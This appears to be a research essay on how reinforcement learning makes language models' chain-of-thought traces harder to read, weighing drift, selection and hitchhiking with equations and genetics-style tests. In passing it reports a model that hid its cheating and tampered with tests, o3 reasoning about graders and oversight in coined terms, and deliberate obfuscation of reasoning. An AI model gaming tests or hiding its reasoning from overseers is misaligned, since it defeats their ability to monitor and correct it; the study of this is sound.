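| Training step | Responses that mixed languages | Mean score, mixed | Mean score, one language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.438 | 0.281 |
| 400 | 66% | 0.524 | 0.386 |
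| 600 | 58% | 0.662 | 0.407 |
| 800 | 73% | 0.681 | 0.441 |
| 1,200 | 86% | 0.555 | 0.611 |
| 1,800 | 100% | 0.688 | none left |
| 2,400 | 100% | 0.688 | none left |

Mixed-language responses scored higher for the first 800 steps and became much more common, which is roughly what selection predicts. Single-language responses scored higher at step 1,200, yet they had disappeared by step 1,800. That reversal in scores may be noise, since the figures fit a sample of 128 responses per checkpoint, which would mean that only 18 of the responses at step 1,200 were in one language.

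However, mixing might have accompanied better reasoning without causing the higher score, in which case it was hitchhiking. To test for a causal effect, Li and colleagues blocked QwQ-32B-Preview from writing English when it answered Chinese problems. Its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark fell by 5.6 percentage points, but the same restriction improved its accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions from the Chinese college entrance exam. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that blocking tokens may itself do some harm, whatever the language.

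*Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) found that denser language switching had no significant effect on accuracy. More fluent switching went with worse accuracy, so a model that switched as smoothly as a bilingual person would not necessarily earn more reward. Mixing seems to help some models on some problems, and selection could spread it in those cases. Mixing is still a fairly mild form of unreadability. *Magistral* reports that outputs in early experiments often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words, but describes them as coherent.

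A word's meaning could also shift because the new meaning is useful. Suppose a model sometimes writes "watchers" for characters in a scenario who might check its work. In one rollout, it uses the word for the hidden tests that will score its code, and thinking about those tests leads it to a solution that passes them. The update makes "watchers" more probable in similar contexts. In later rollouts, the model uses the word for tests more often, and sometimes for any kind of grader. Each change is small, and only the model has to learn the new sense.

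Something like this happened to OpenAI's o3. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya examined checkpoints from part of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training, to study how often the model reasoned about grading or oversight from outside the scenario it was in. The model rarely used the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" early on, but later used them more often and increasingly to refer to something outside the scenario. The researchers needed extensive manual review to find these terms, which are much less conspicuous than the repeated "disclaim" and "illusions" in o3's loops.

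This fits the selection account but doesn't establish it. Thinking about graders may help a model earn reward, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya suspect it is broadly useful. But the word "graders" would have worked just as well. Selection could have favoured the thought while chance determined the word for it. "Redwood" is a clearer example. The model seems to use this name, probably from Redwood Research, for nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. In five test environments it wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". It is hard to see why that name would earn more reward than "evaluator". A direct test would replace the odd terms with ordinary ones and measure whether the model did worse.

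Schoen has argued that compression and semantic shift are separate effects, that length penalties explain only the compression, and that the shift is the bigger problem for readers. If so, removing a length penalty would leave the semantic shift in place. Some support comes from an OpenAI test environment in which the model had to decide whether to falsify logs. During training, the model reasoned about oversight steadily more often, while its traces stayed about the same length.

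### Theorem 3

Sullivan and Koller offer a more general argument that reward and readability conflict. Their Theorem 1 showed that outcome-only training *permits* unlimited drift. In Theorem 3, Sullivan and Koller prove that any cap on drift also caps reward. For every limit ε on language drift, there is a looser limit δ that allows a higher expected reward *R*:

$$\max_{\mathrm{LD}(\pi)\,\le\,\delta} R(\pi) \;>\; \max_{\mathrm{LD}(\pi)\,\le\,\epsilon} R(\pi)$$

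The proof starts with an optimal model, π\*, which always gives the answer most likely to be correct. It gives every other answer zero probability, although human language is assumed to give each of them some. The model's drift is therefore infinite, so any finite cap excludes it.

Mixing a little of π\* into the best model that the cap ε allows produces a model that earns more reward. This mixture must exceed the cap, because otherwise the original model would not have been the best one within it. The mixture still gives every text some probability, so its drift is finite, and we can use that drift as δ.

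This proof works for *any* traces that π\* might write. It relies entirely on the answers. To see how much that matters, we can split the drift into two parts:

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(P^{HL}(z \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(z \mid x))\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(P^{HL}(y \mid x,z)\,\|\,\pi(y \mid x,z))\big]$$

The first part measures how far the traces are from human traces. The second measures how far the answers are from the ones people give after the same trace.

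Suppose a model writes the same traces as people, with the same frequencies, so that the first part is zero. Suppose also that people give a wrong answer 10% of the time, whatever their trace, because they slip at the last step. If the model slips 1% of the time, its drift is 0.14. If it slips once in a million attempts, its drift is 1.06, and as its error rate approaches zero, its drift goes to infinity. This drift comes entirely from the model making fewer mistakes than people.

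A cap might reduce performance very little. In the same example, a limit of 1 on drift would still let the model get all but about two answers in a million right. The theorem guarantees some loss from a cap but doesn't determine its size. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge this, and they haven't yet tested the theorem experimentally. They suggest that it might explain why rewards for keeping to one language can reduce performance. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a test of such a reward on a 7-billion-parameter model, with a slight loss in coding and comparable results in maths. Both findings are compatible with the theorem, since it allows for a loss too small to measure.

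Sullivan and Koller recognise that the divergence can come entirely from the answers, but they argue that this still counts as language drift. Their example is a problem that people usually get wrong. If a model kept writing people's mistaken traces but followed them with correct answers, it would no longer be using those traces in the ordinary way. They conclude that the meaning of the traces must have changed.

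This is a reasonable point about a model that keeps the mistaken traces. But the model might also compute the answer internally, without using its trace. The trace would then be misleading, though its words wouldn't have acquired a new meaning.

More importantly, the model could write better traces in plain language. Suppose 1% of human attempts at the problem are soundly reasoned and correct, and the other 99% are wrong. If training reverses those proportions without changing how either kind of attempt is written, the drift is about 4.5. The model then mostly writes like the people who succeed, and anyone who could follow their solutions could follow the model's. So Theorem 3 shows that a model can't be as accurate as possible while staying close to the full distribution of human attempts, including the wrong ones. That is compatible with readable reasoning, and it doesn't show that unreadable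 text earns more reward.

### Notation and dense English

Sceptics of the efficient-language hypothesis point out that people who solve hard problems invent new notation rather than new languages. Calculus came with new symbols, but mathematicians still put them in ordinary sentences. Lojban, a language designed to be less ambiguous than natural ones, hasn't played a part in any important scientific discovery. If a new language were a good tool for solving problems, someone would probably have used one by now.

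The usual reply is that people have to be understood by others. A mathematician who invented a private language would have to teach it to collaborators and translate every result before anyone else could check or use it. Only the model has to be able to read its own trace. Inventing a language would also take a person a lot of separate work, whereas reinforcement learning changes how a model uses words as a side effect of training on other tasks.

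That reply is a reason to think the human record may be a poor guide to models, but it doesn't show that a new language would help them. A model starts with a great deal of practice in English and none in the new language. Selection can reach that language only through intermediate forms, and each must earn at least as much reward as the English it replaces. This is easy to imagine for a shortened phrase or a word used in a broader sense, but much harder for a whole new grammar.

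However, notation alone could make a trace unreadable. Someone who doesn't know the symbols can't follow a page of mathematics, even if the surrounding sentences are in English. A few dozen undefined private terms would have a similar effect on a trace. So readers could lose the ability to follow a model's reasoning even if the sceptics are right that models won't invent languages.

Another objection is that models could become much more concise before they had to give up ordinary English. A good essay by George Orwell conveys far more per sentence than a typical trace, and people can still read it. *Shorthand for Thought* (2026) supports this objection. It found that traces contain many stock phrases for things like backtracking, checking and hedging. Adding single tokens for these phrases to the models' vocabulary shortened the traces modestly without removing any steps or making them unreadable.

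The newest models' reasoning may have less repetition left to cut. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) extracted reasoning from several closed models and compressed it with zlib, a standard file-compression program. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra had the least compressible traces on all three benchmarks, meaning they contained the fewest repeated patterns. Compressibility doesn't measure legibility, since a tightly written essay and a random string of letters both compress badly.

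Even if there is plenty of room, selection won't necessarily lead a model to use it. An update can only reinforce text the model has already sampled. A rollout can easily produce clipped sentences by chance, because it only has to leave out a few words. Concise, polished prose requires choosing what to say and how to order it, and under a length penalty it gets no more reward than equally short notes that lead to the same answer.

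## Useless text reinforced because it accompanies success

According to the hitchhiking account, training makes useless text more common when it appears alongside reasoning that earns reward. Neither chance nor selection fully explains this effect.

### Vestigial reasoning

In *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, Caleb Biddulph (2025) argues that much of a trained model's reasoning is a leftover from training, like a vestigial organ. His main example comes from *Do models say what they learn?*, in which Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open chat model, to write an analysis of a loan application and then approve or reject it. The applications listed details such as age, job, nationality, income and expenses. A hidden rule rewarded the model for approving Canadians and rejecting Americans.

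The model learned the rule within about 150 training steps and followed it on 99.5% of new applications, but nationality never appeared as a reason in its traces. In one pair of applications that differed only in nationality, expenses exceeded income by 1,090 dollars. The model called this shortfall a minor concern for the Canadian and a possible sign of financial strain for the American.

Biddulph explains the result roughly as follows:

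1. Early in training, the model approves some Canadians by chance, perhaps after writing that they have stable jobs.
2. Those rollouts earn more reward, so the update makes approving Canadians more likely, along with the remarks about jobs.
3. The model learns to go by nationality. It can do this inside the network, without writing the rule down.
4. From then on, a trace that states the rule earns no more than one that doesn't. Nothing in the reward removes the remarks about jobs, so they stay.

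If this is right, the trained model should not need its trace. Arditi tested this at Biddulph's request by making the model give its recommendation immediately. It followed the rule 73.6% of the time with the original prompt and 81.3% with a prompt that didn't ask for an analysis. Guessing would score about 50%, so the model kept roughly half to two-thirds of its margin over guessing. Biddulph attributes the loss to the unfamiliar format.

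Another test suggests the trace did matter. Arditi and colleagues took 1,200 cases in which the trace didn't mention nationality, switched the nationality in the application, and left the trace unchanged. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, so the model mostly followed its trace even when the rule now required the opposite decision. The remarks about jobs and deficits misrepresented the rule, but they still carried the decision from the application to the answer. The model could often do without them, so they were partly redundant but not useless.

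Arditi and colleagues also tried rules based on other attributes. Reasoning from an attribute usually became more common if it had tended to accompany correct answers before training, and became rarer if it had tended to accompany wrong ones. Biddulph takes this as evidence that training reinforces whatever correlates with reward. But when the rule is to approve people whose income exceeds their expenses, pointing out the surplus probably helps the model approve them, so selection can explain why that reasoning became more common. Vestigial text may therefore spread while it is useful and remain afterwards because dropping it doesn't increase reward.

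Biddulph applies the same idea to the OpenAI model that learned to hide its cheating. Its traces began with a long attempt to solve the problem and ended with a vague hint before it tampered with the tests. Biddulph thinks the attempt was left over from when the model was trying to solve the problem honestly.

### Spandrels

Some text may never have been useful. In *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, 1a3orn (2025) calls such text a spandrel, evolutionary biologists' term for a trait that arises as a by-product. 1a3orn compares it to the red socks an athlete wears to every important game after winning a few big games in them. A model might reason well, repeat a word by mistake, and then reach the right answer. The training update reinforces the repetition along with the reasoning, so the model may make the same mistake the next time it reasons that way.

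Suppose a model finds a good method in half of its rollouts. It answers correctly 80% of the time with the method and 20% without it. It stumbles in 30% of the rollouts with the method and 10% of the others, and stumbling has no effect on the answer. Rollouts with a stumble are correct 65% of the time, and the rest 46%. The covariance rule gives the stumble an average push of 0.06, slightly more than the 0.05 for the useful shorthand in the earlier example.

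However, the covariance rule assumes that the model is equally likely to use the word in every rollout. When the probability depends on the preceding text, the update has to subtract $p_i$, the probability that the model already gave the stumble at that point in rollout *i*:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} (u_i - p_i)\,A_i$$

Here $p_i$ is 0.3 after the good method and 0.1 otherwise, and the average push falls from 0.06 to zero. After the good method, the model is equally likely to succeed with or without a stumble, so the rollouts without a stumble cancel the push from the rollouts with one.

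This makes hitchhiking weaker than in the informal story, but it can still happen. If the good method spreads to every rollout, stumbles rise from 20% to 30% of rollouts, even though the model is no more likely to stumble after any given piece of reasoning. This rise, which stops at 30%, is the closest parallel to genetic hitchhiking. A network also uses the same weights for many habits, so an update that strengthens the good method might also strengthen stumbling. The formula doesn't give the size of that side effect.

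Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, measured how single GRPO updates changed the probability of each token. Nearly half of the tokens moved in the opposite direction to their rollout's advantage, because other rollouts in the batch contained the same tokens. When the researchers trained only on successful rollouts, the probability increases went mainly to formatting and template tokens. Including failed rollouts shifted the increases towards words involved in reasoning, so failed rollouts do much to keep useless text from being reinforced.

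That protection is weakest for rare text. If only 1 rollout in 16 succeeds and only that one contains an odd string, no failed rollout offsets the string's reinforcement. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that a rare success receives an especially large advantage even though it may be luck. *STAPO* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) traces instability in training to about 0.01% of tokens, which contribute little to correct answers but receive the full reward and cause unusually large updates. Blocking those updates improved average performance on six maths benchmarks.

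GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so when 15 of 16 rollouts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of only about +0.26, far less than a lone success gets. *A theory regarding the cause of strange words in the CoT*, an informal version of this account, is therefore mistaken in proposing that strange words receive stronger reinforcement as the model's average reward rises.

### Gibberish in Meta's coding model

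*CWM* (2025), Meta's paper on an open coding model, gives the most direct report of reinforced gibberish. Gibberish usually lowered the reward and became rarer early in reinforcement learning. It could increase again later when "some successful gibberish trajectories get reinforced", especially on tasks where the model worked as an agent on real software for up to 128 turns per attempt. Schoen pointed out the paper in the comments on 1a3orn's post.

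Meta's researchers stopped the increase by discarding any rollout that contained a token both rare in the vocabulary and very improbable in context. The threshold was a probability of about 1 in 950,000, far below the 1 in 128,256 that a uniformly random choice would give.

The early decline suggests that gibberish wasn't generally useful, which fits hitchhiking better than selection. But the paper doesn't report a test of whether the later gibberish helped, and the filter would have stopped useful gibberish too.

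The original GRPO averages the loss over a rollout's length, so padding a failed rollout weakens the penalty on each token. This could encourage useless text even if that text never accompanied success. The paper makes this explanation less likely, because Meta's researchers had removed the averaging and gibberish still increased.

### Deletion and length penalties

Hitchhiking and selection both tend to spread the same forms each time a model is trained. If good reasoning tends to come with a certain filler phrase in the starting model, repeated training runs should tend to favour that phrase, whereas under neutral drift different runs should favour different phrases. Deleting the phrase from a trace should reduce accuracy under selection, but not under hitchhiking or drift. The best evidence for hitchhiking would therefore be a form that spreads in run after run and can be deleted without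 reducing accuracy.

A length penalty should remove useless text, because useless tokens then lower the reward, though it also encourages clipped sentences. Biddulph agrees that a penalty would probably remove vestigial reasoning, and expects that the loan model would end up writing no reasoning trace at all. But Biddulph advises against using a penalty because it could also encourage the model to hide reasoning in fewer tokens.

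Requiring longer traces may encourage useless text. In the comments on *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, a researcher describes training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on forecasting questions. Its traces kept shrinking, so the researcher penalised it for straying from a target length. A target of about 600 tokens gave normal traces, 1,000 gave strange ones, and 1,600 gave complete gibberish. The researcher concluded that the model was producing harmless filler to reach the target. The filler earned reward for its length, regardless of its content. This evidence is anecdotal because the researcher had deleted the logs.

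### Could the filler help?

Text that means nothing to a reader can still help the model. Each extra token gives the network another round of computation before it answers. Jose (2025) reports in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* that accuracy fell when he removed illegible text, and he rejects the strongest version of the claim that such text is a meaningless by-product. Commenting on 1a3orn's post, Jose suggested that odd tokens might help by triggering further computation, and Schoen agreed.

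Filler might also help a model move on from a failing approach. In a trace that 1a3orn quotes, a model repeats "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times, writes "Ok I'm going insane", and then decides to step back. A model can't simply ignore what it has just written, but it can put more text between its old approach and its next attempt. If the next attempt then succeeds more often, the update reinforces the apparent breakdown. 1a3orn calls this context refresh.

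In both cases the filler would be spreading by selection, even if the choice of words didn't matter. Deletion alone can't distinguish this from a useful private language, because accuracy should fall either way. Replacing the odd words with the same number of dots would help, because accuracy should hold if only the extra computation matters and fall if the words carry information. Deleting or replacing words also gives the model a trace unlike those it saw in training, which could reduce accuracy by itself.

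### Six causes of strange text

Spandrels and context refresh are two of the six possible causes in 1a3orn's typology. The last column of the table lists the account that best fits each cause.

| Cause | How the text arises | Account |
|---|---|---|
| New, better language | Words gain new uses that help the model reason | Selection |
| Spandrels | Useless text accompanies good reasoning | Hitchhiking |
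| Context refresh | Filler helps the model abandon a failing approach | Selection |
| Deliberate obfuscation | The model hides its reasoning from readers | Selection, if hiding earns reward |
| Natural drift | Wording wanders without any benefit | Neutral drift |
| Conflicting habits | Two learned routines interfere with each other | Closest to hitchhiking |

A model learns to obfuscate its reasoning only if something rewards hiding it, such as OpenAI's penalty for traces that revealed cheating. 1a3orn doubts that obfuscation explains o3's vocabulary. The word "marinade" was 8,344 times as common in o3's traces on science questions as in ordinary text, but only 6,943 times as common on alignment puzzles, where a model would have more reason to expect that someone is checking.

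Text produced by conflicting habits is the hardest kind to classify. 1a3orn compares it to a distracted person putting the milk in the cupboard and the cereal in the fridge. Each habit may have spread because it earned reward, with the confused text as a by-product of their conflict. But unlike most useless text that is reinforced because it accompanies success, this kind should appear mainly on unusual questions and shouldn't increase much during training.

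1a3orn also suggests ways to tell some of the causes apart. A working language should probably follow the Zipf–Mandelbrot law, in which a few words are very common and most are rare. Filler that refreshes the context should come in large chunks and be less common when a model can use tools, because a tool call also interrupts a repetitive line of thought. Meta's gibberish grew especially on tasks with tools, which is weak evidence against context refresh as its cause.

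### From accident to use

These causes can also follow one another. 1a3orn suggests that a strange form might start as a spandrel, persist because it refreshes the context, and eventually become part of how the model reasons.

For example, a model might write "marinade" by accident in a few successful rollouts and, by chance, become more likely to write it after a certain kind of reasoning. As that reasoning becomes more common, so does the word. Because the word now appears mostly after a promising start, the model could learn to treat it as a cue to finish the calculation instead of trying another method. If that improves accuracy, selection will then preserve a word that had previously spread only by hitchhiking.

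A commenter on *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* expects models to make use of gibberish by default, since it is already in the trace and may as well be useful. The experiments produced gibberish but showed no clear sign that the model used it. With unusually random sampling during training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to write strings of foreign words and programming terms between correct steps of arithmetic. Its accuracy held steady or improved, and the necessary reasoning remained readable.

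The same commenter predicts that experiments will seem to contradict one another, with gibberish having no effect in one model, being replaceable in another and being necessary in a third. Deleting text from a finished model's traces shows only whether the model depends on it now. To learn how the text spread, researchers would have to repeat the test on earlier checkpoints. If a word first spread only because it accompanied successful reasoning, deleting it should not affect accuracy while the word is spreading, and should reduce accuracy only later.

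## What each account predicts as training goes on

A finished model's traces can look the same whether chance, selection or hitchhiking shaped them. The accounts' predictions differ more about how traces change during training, which researchers can check by comparing checkpoints, the copies of a model saved as it trains. A very simple model of training shows what to look for.

### A random walk, a steady push and an anchor

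Take one feature of the text, such as how strongly the model prefers "thus" to "so". Let $d_t$ be how far this preference has moved after $t$ training steps, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of choosing "thus"). At each step,

$$d_{t+1} = d_t + s - k\,d_t + \sigma\,\varepsilon_t$$

Here $\varepsilon_t$ is a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so $\sigma$ is the typical size of a chance push. The steady push $s$ has the same direction at every step. The anchor pulls the preference back towards its starting point with strength $k$.

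Without an anchor ($k = 0$), the typical distance from the start under neutral drift ($s = 0$) is $\sigma\sqrt{t}$, in a direction that differs from run to run. Under selection, the mean distance is $st$, in the same direction in every run, with the same random spread around it. With an anchor, the mean settles at $s/k$, where selection and the anchor's pull balance, and the variance settles near $\sigma^2/(2k)$.

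Suppose σ = 0.01 and s = 0.0005, the same one-to-twenty ratio as in the earlier example of a small bias. The two effects are equal at step 400, at 0.2 each. By step 1,600, chance has typically moved the preference by 0.4, and the steady push has moved it by 0.8. If the model started by using the two words equally often, a shift of 0.8 means it now writes "thus" 69% of the time. A shift of 0.4 would give about 60% or 40%, depending on its direction.

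An anchor with k = 0.01 removes most of this. The spread from drift settles near 0.07 and the selected offset at 0.05, so "thus" stays within a few percentage points of 50% in most runs. The offset is smaller than the spread, so a single checkpoint from one run wouldn't reveal it. The average of eight seeds has a standard error of 0.025, so the offset is two standard errors from zero.

This simplification treats $s$, $k$ and $\sigma$ as constants and each feature as independent, but in a real network the pushes change during training and features share weights. GRPO's clipping rule also produces a steady push even when rewards are random, so evidence of a steady push counts against pure chance but isn't enough to show selection.

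The constant push is least realistic when the anchor is very weak, because $s/k$ then grows without limit. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses rewards that depend only on whether an output is valid. As the KL penalty shrinks towards zero, the best model approaches the starting model restricted to its valid outputs. In the earlier example, the model used a useful shorthand in half its rollouts, which raised accuracy from 45% to 55%. Use of the shorthand would settle at 55% of rollouts. The useless stumble that tended to follow a good method would rise from 20% to 26%. So a shared offset can persist despite an anchor under hitchhiking as well as under selection.

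### Why steady growth fits both accounts

A total over many random walks looks smooth even though each walk is erratic. Suppose a researcher tracks 1,000 independent features, squares each one's distance from the start and adds up the squares. Under pure drift, with the same σ, the total averages 40 at step 400 and 80 at step 800. Its standard deviation between runs is only about 1.8 at step 400, so the plot would be close to a straight line. A readability score that falls steadily during training is therefore compatible with drift.

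A change in a single word's frequency can also look like selection when it is due to chance. Ahern, Newberry and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary forces in language change*, simulated a word whose frequency changed only by chance. The full series fluctuated visibly, but grouping it into time periods, as linguists do with historical texts, produced the S-shaped curve that linguists had usually taken as a sign of selection.

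### How fast the KL divergence grows

The rate of growth is more informative. For a choice between two words, a small shift $d$ in log-odds changes the KL divergence from the starting model by about

$$D_{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)\,d^2$$

where $p$ is the original probability of one of the words. The divergence behaves like a squared distance, so it should grow roughly with $t$ under drift and with $t^2$ under selection. If training doubles in length, drift doubles the divergence and selection quadruples it. When every feature has both kinds of push, the factor starts near 2 and approaches 4. With the numbers above, it is 3 between steps 400 and 800.

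In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained GPT-3-style models with reinforcement learning against a reward model, a network that scores responses as a human judge might. Without a KL penalty, the KL divergence from the initial model grew approximately quadratically with the number of training steps, as expected from a steady push.

A related prediction doesn't depend on how fast training runs. If a few useful features improve steadily while most of the divergence comes from neutral wandering, reward and divergence both grow linearly with $t$, so a plot of one against the other should be a straight line. If the divergence comes mainly from steady pushes, reward should instead be proportional to the square root of the divergence. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) found approximately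 the square-root relation.

Both results come from training in which the reward model scored the response itself, which put direct pressure on the wording. They show that steady pressure can account for most of the total divergence, but they provide little evidence about text that nobody grades. Gao and colleagues also note that a model can change in ways unrelated to reward, which raises the divergence without raising the score. Neutral drift would be a change of this kind.

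A total over all features can hide either process. If all the features have noise but only a tenth have a steady push, the steady part overtakes the random part at step 4,000 instead of step 400. Conversely, a model learning to solve harder problems has to change its reasoning, which could make the total grow quadratically even if the odd words in the same traces only drift. A useful measurement would therefore cover only the wording in question.

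Divergence follows a different curve in runs anchored to a fixed reference model. *FABSVer* (2026) trained models to solve maths problems and verify their own answers. Late in training, divergence from the reference grew little and the reward improved more slowly. When the researchers replaced the reference with the current model at steps 273, 546 and 819, the divergence dropped to about zero each time and the reward could continue to rise.

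In the simple model, with k = 0.01 and the reference reset every 400 steps, the selected offset reaches about 0.2 by step 1,600, compared with 0.05 under a fixed anchor and 0.8 under none. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's developers used the same reset interval. The spread from drift reaches about 0.14, compared with 0.07 under a fixed anchor. A low divergence from a recently reset reference therefore doesn't mean that the text has stayed close to where it began.

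### Straight lines in outcome-only training

Drift and selection should both be clearest in training without a KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025) describes an open training system that drops the penalty because a model learning long reasoning may need to move far from its starting point.

In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 12 such settings with models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They had the starting model write traces for competition maths problems, then measured the probability that each later checkpoint assigned to every token in those traces. A token's log probability tended to follow a straight line over training. In the median case, the line accounted for 73% to 84% of the variation, depending on the setting, compared with 34% in a run of supervised fine-tuning. "Wait" and "but" became steadily more probable, while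 "earlier" and "alternatively" became less probable. Tokens in calculations barely changed, and some phrases fluctuated without a trend.

A good straight-line fit is weaker evidence of a steady push than it seems. Lines fitted to a large number of pure random walks account for 60% of the total variation, because a walk that happens to have moved far stays far away. The reported figures are higher, but not by much.

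A more convincing test is whether early weight changes predict later improvement. Wang and colleagues drew a line from a model's weights at the start to its weights at step 300, then extended it without further training. Accuracy on the AIME kept improving up to about step 900 on that line. A random walk has no tendency to continue in its past direction, so extending one wouldn't improve accuracy. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that the dominant direction of the weight changes followed a nearly straight path that tracked reasoning accuracy.

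So the part of the change that improves accuracy is strongly directional, but the unreadable wording may not be. Wang and colleagues used traces from the starting model, which would contain few of the forms that arose later in training. Their mathematical explanation also allows for hitchhiking. Under certain assumptions, the update stays close to the average direction that makes the starting model's successful rollouts more likely. That direction can include habits that merely accompany success, if the network can't strengthen what produces success without strengthening them too.

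### Why change can stop without an anchor

A form can stop spreading under either account. Under drift, one wording can replace all the others by chance, which leaves no variation. Under selection, a model can reach an optimum, for instance when cutting more words would make its answers less accurate.

Training can also slow because a group whose rollouts all get the same score produces no update. If a model solves a problem 95% of the time, all 16 rollouts will succeed in 44% of groups. At 99% accuracy, they will all succeed in 85% of groups. Both the steady push and the noise then shrink, so a plateau late in training doesn't show that a wording has reached its best form.

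Further tests should distinguish three reasons why the wording might have stopped changing. If it stopped because all the rollouts in each group were earning the same reward, training on harder problems should make it change again. If chance had fixed one form, runs with other seeds should have settled on other forms. If the model had reached an optimum, most seeds should stop at about the same point, and changing the wording further should lower the reward. A reward for brevity complicates this, because rollouts that are all correct can still earn different rewards if their lengths differ. Clipped sentences could then keep spreading after accuracy has levelled off.

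### Adding an anchor late

Suppose a developer trains without an anchor for 1,600 steps and then adds one with k = 0.01. After another 500 steps, less than 1% of a drifted feature's earlier distance remains, apart from the usual spread of 0.07. A selected feature falls from 0.8 to about 0.055. Both changes reverse almost completely, so the developer can't tell from the return to ordinary wording whether drift or selection had changed it.

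Replacing an unreadable form with ordinary wording should lower reward if the form spread by selection, because it was helping the model earn reward, but should leave reward unchanged if the form was neutral and spread by drift. Selection should also shift the wording in the same direction across training runs with different random seeds.

It is hard to measure how much removing the strange words lowers reward, because a KL penalty acts on the whole text and may also undo useful reasoning. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, adding a penalty had much the same effect on the true quality of responses as stopping training early, so a fall in reward might mean only that the model has returned to an earlier stage. A better test would target only the strange words, for example by penalising a particular set of them, and compare the result with an equally strong penalty on ordinary words of similar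 frequency.

### When selection makes runs disagree

The simple model predicts that selection moves every seed in the same direction. This prediction can fail when a useful form is rare at the start of training, because an AI can learn from the form only after using it successfully.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) tested this with very small language models trained from scratch on text puzzles. In a typical puzzle, a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After two failures with the key, the better choice is the hammer. The researchers varied how often the models had seen that switch, then trained them with a version of GRPO with no KL penalty.

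When the switch was rare, most runs learned it for all nine puzzle rules or for none. Of 210 runs, 138 learned it for none, 53 for all nine, and 19 for some. Of two runs with the same settings, one could learn it for every rule and the other for none, even though switching earned more reward in both.

The researchers could predict a run's chance of learning the switch from the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt would switch and win. About 10 such groups gave a 10% chance, 35 gave 50% and 80 gave 90%. When the switch made up 1 in 232 or fewer of the relevant decisions in the models' original training data, none of 90 runs learned it. With four to eight times as much reinforcement learning, 15 of 20 runs at the 1-in-232 level learned it.

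If the threshold of 35 applied to DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts, a new form would need to appear in a successful rollout about once in 150,000 attempts to have an even chance of spreading. The true figure could be very different, since the threshold depended on the learning rate, the optimiser and the size of the model. Even so, a strange form that is useful but rare could probably spread in one training run and vanish in another.

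Disagreement between seeds is therefore weaker evidence for drift than the simple model suggests. The pattern of disagreement helps distinguish drift from selection. Drift should spread the seeds out gradually on both sides of the starting point. Selection for a rare form should split them into two clusters, with higher reward in the cluster that adopted the form. Longer training should move more seeds into that cluster.

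### The frequency increment test

Geneticists have a statistical test for telling drift from selection when they have frequencies at several times but don't know the size of the population. Feder, Kryazhimskiy and Plotkin (2013), in *Identifying Signatures of Selection in Genetic Time Series*, call it the frequency increment test. If a variant's frequency goes from $x$ to $x'$ over a time $\Delta t$, the test rescales the change as

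$$Y = \frac{x' - x}{\sqrt{2x(1-x)\,\Delta t}}$$

Chance changes a variant's frequency more when that frequency is near 50% and when more time has passed, and the denominator corrects for both effects. Under drift, the rescaled changes are roughly normally distributed with a mean of zero. An ordinary t-test can then check whether their mean is too far from zero for drift to be a likely explanation, given how much they vary.

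Suppose a word's share at six equally spaced checkpoints is 20%, 26%, 31%, 38%, 44% and 50%. The rescaled changes average 0.093 and barely vary, so *t* is about 17 and *p* is below 0.001. If the shares were instead 20%, 35%, 28%, 47%, 39% and 50%, the average would be 0.101, but the changes would vary much more, so *t* would be only 1.1 and *p* would be 0.32. Both series rise by the same amount, but the test rejects drift only for the steady one.

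The test needs at least three time points. It loses power when selection is very weak, and also when selection is so strong that the variant takes over between measurements. A positive result could also come from hitchhiking, in which a variant spreads because it always accompanies another variant that is under selection.

### Verbs, and the problem of grouping

Ahern and colleagues applied the test to English grammar in a paper whose revised version appeared in *Nature* in 2017 with Newberry as first author. They examined 36 verbs with competing past-tense forms in American texts from 1810 to 2009. They couldn't reject drift for 30 of the verbs. Of the other six, four were becoming irregular, as when "sneaked" changed to "snuck", and two were becoming regular.

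They also studied how "You asked not" became "You did not ask". Drift could explain the rise of "do" in questions, but not in negative statements and commands. They suggest that "do" first became common in questions by chance, which then led to selection for it elsewhere. Similarly, a model might pick up a word by accident that later becomes useful.

Among the verbs whose changes were consistent with drift, chance affected the rarer ones more, as it does in smaller populations. If drift causes unreadable traces, the wording a model uses in rare situations should likewise vary more between training runs with different random seeds than the wording it uses in common ones.

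In *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora*, Karjus, Kirby and colleagues (2018) repeated the analysis with 13 ways of grouping the texts into periods. Most groupings still gave about three to seven verbs under selection, so the broad conclusion held, but which verbs showed selection depended on the grouping. "Sneak" did so under almost all groupings that gave each period a similar number of examples, but under none that used periods of equal length.

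Their simulations explain some of this. Grouping smooths out noise, which increases false positives when there is no selection. When selection is strong, grouping can hide it by leaving too few points during the change. Selection also often produces S-shaped curves, which tend to violate the test's assumption that changes are normally distributed.

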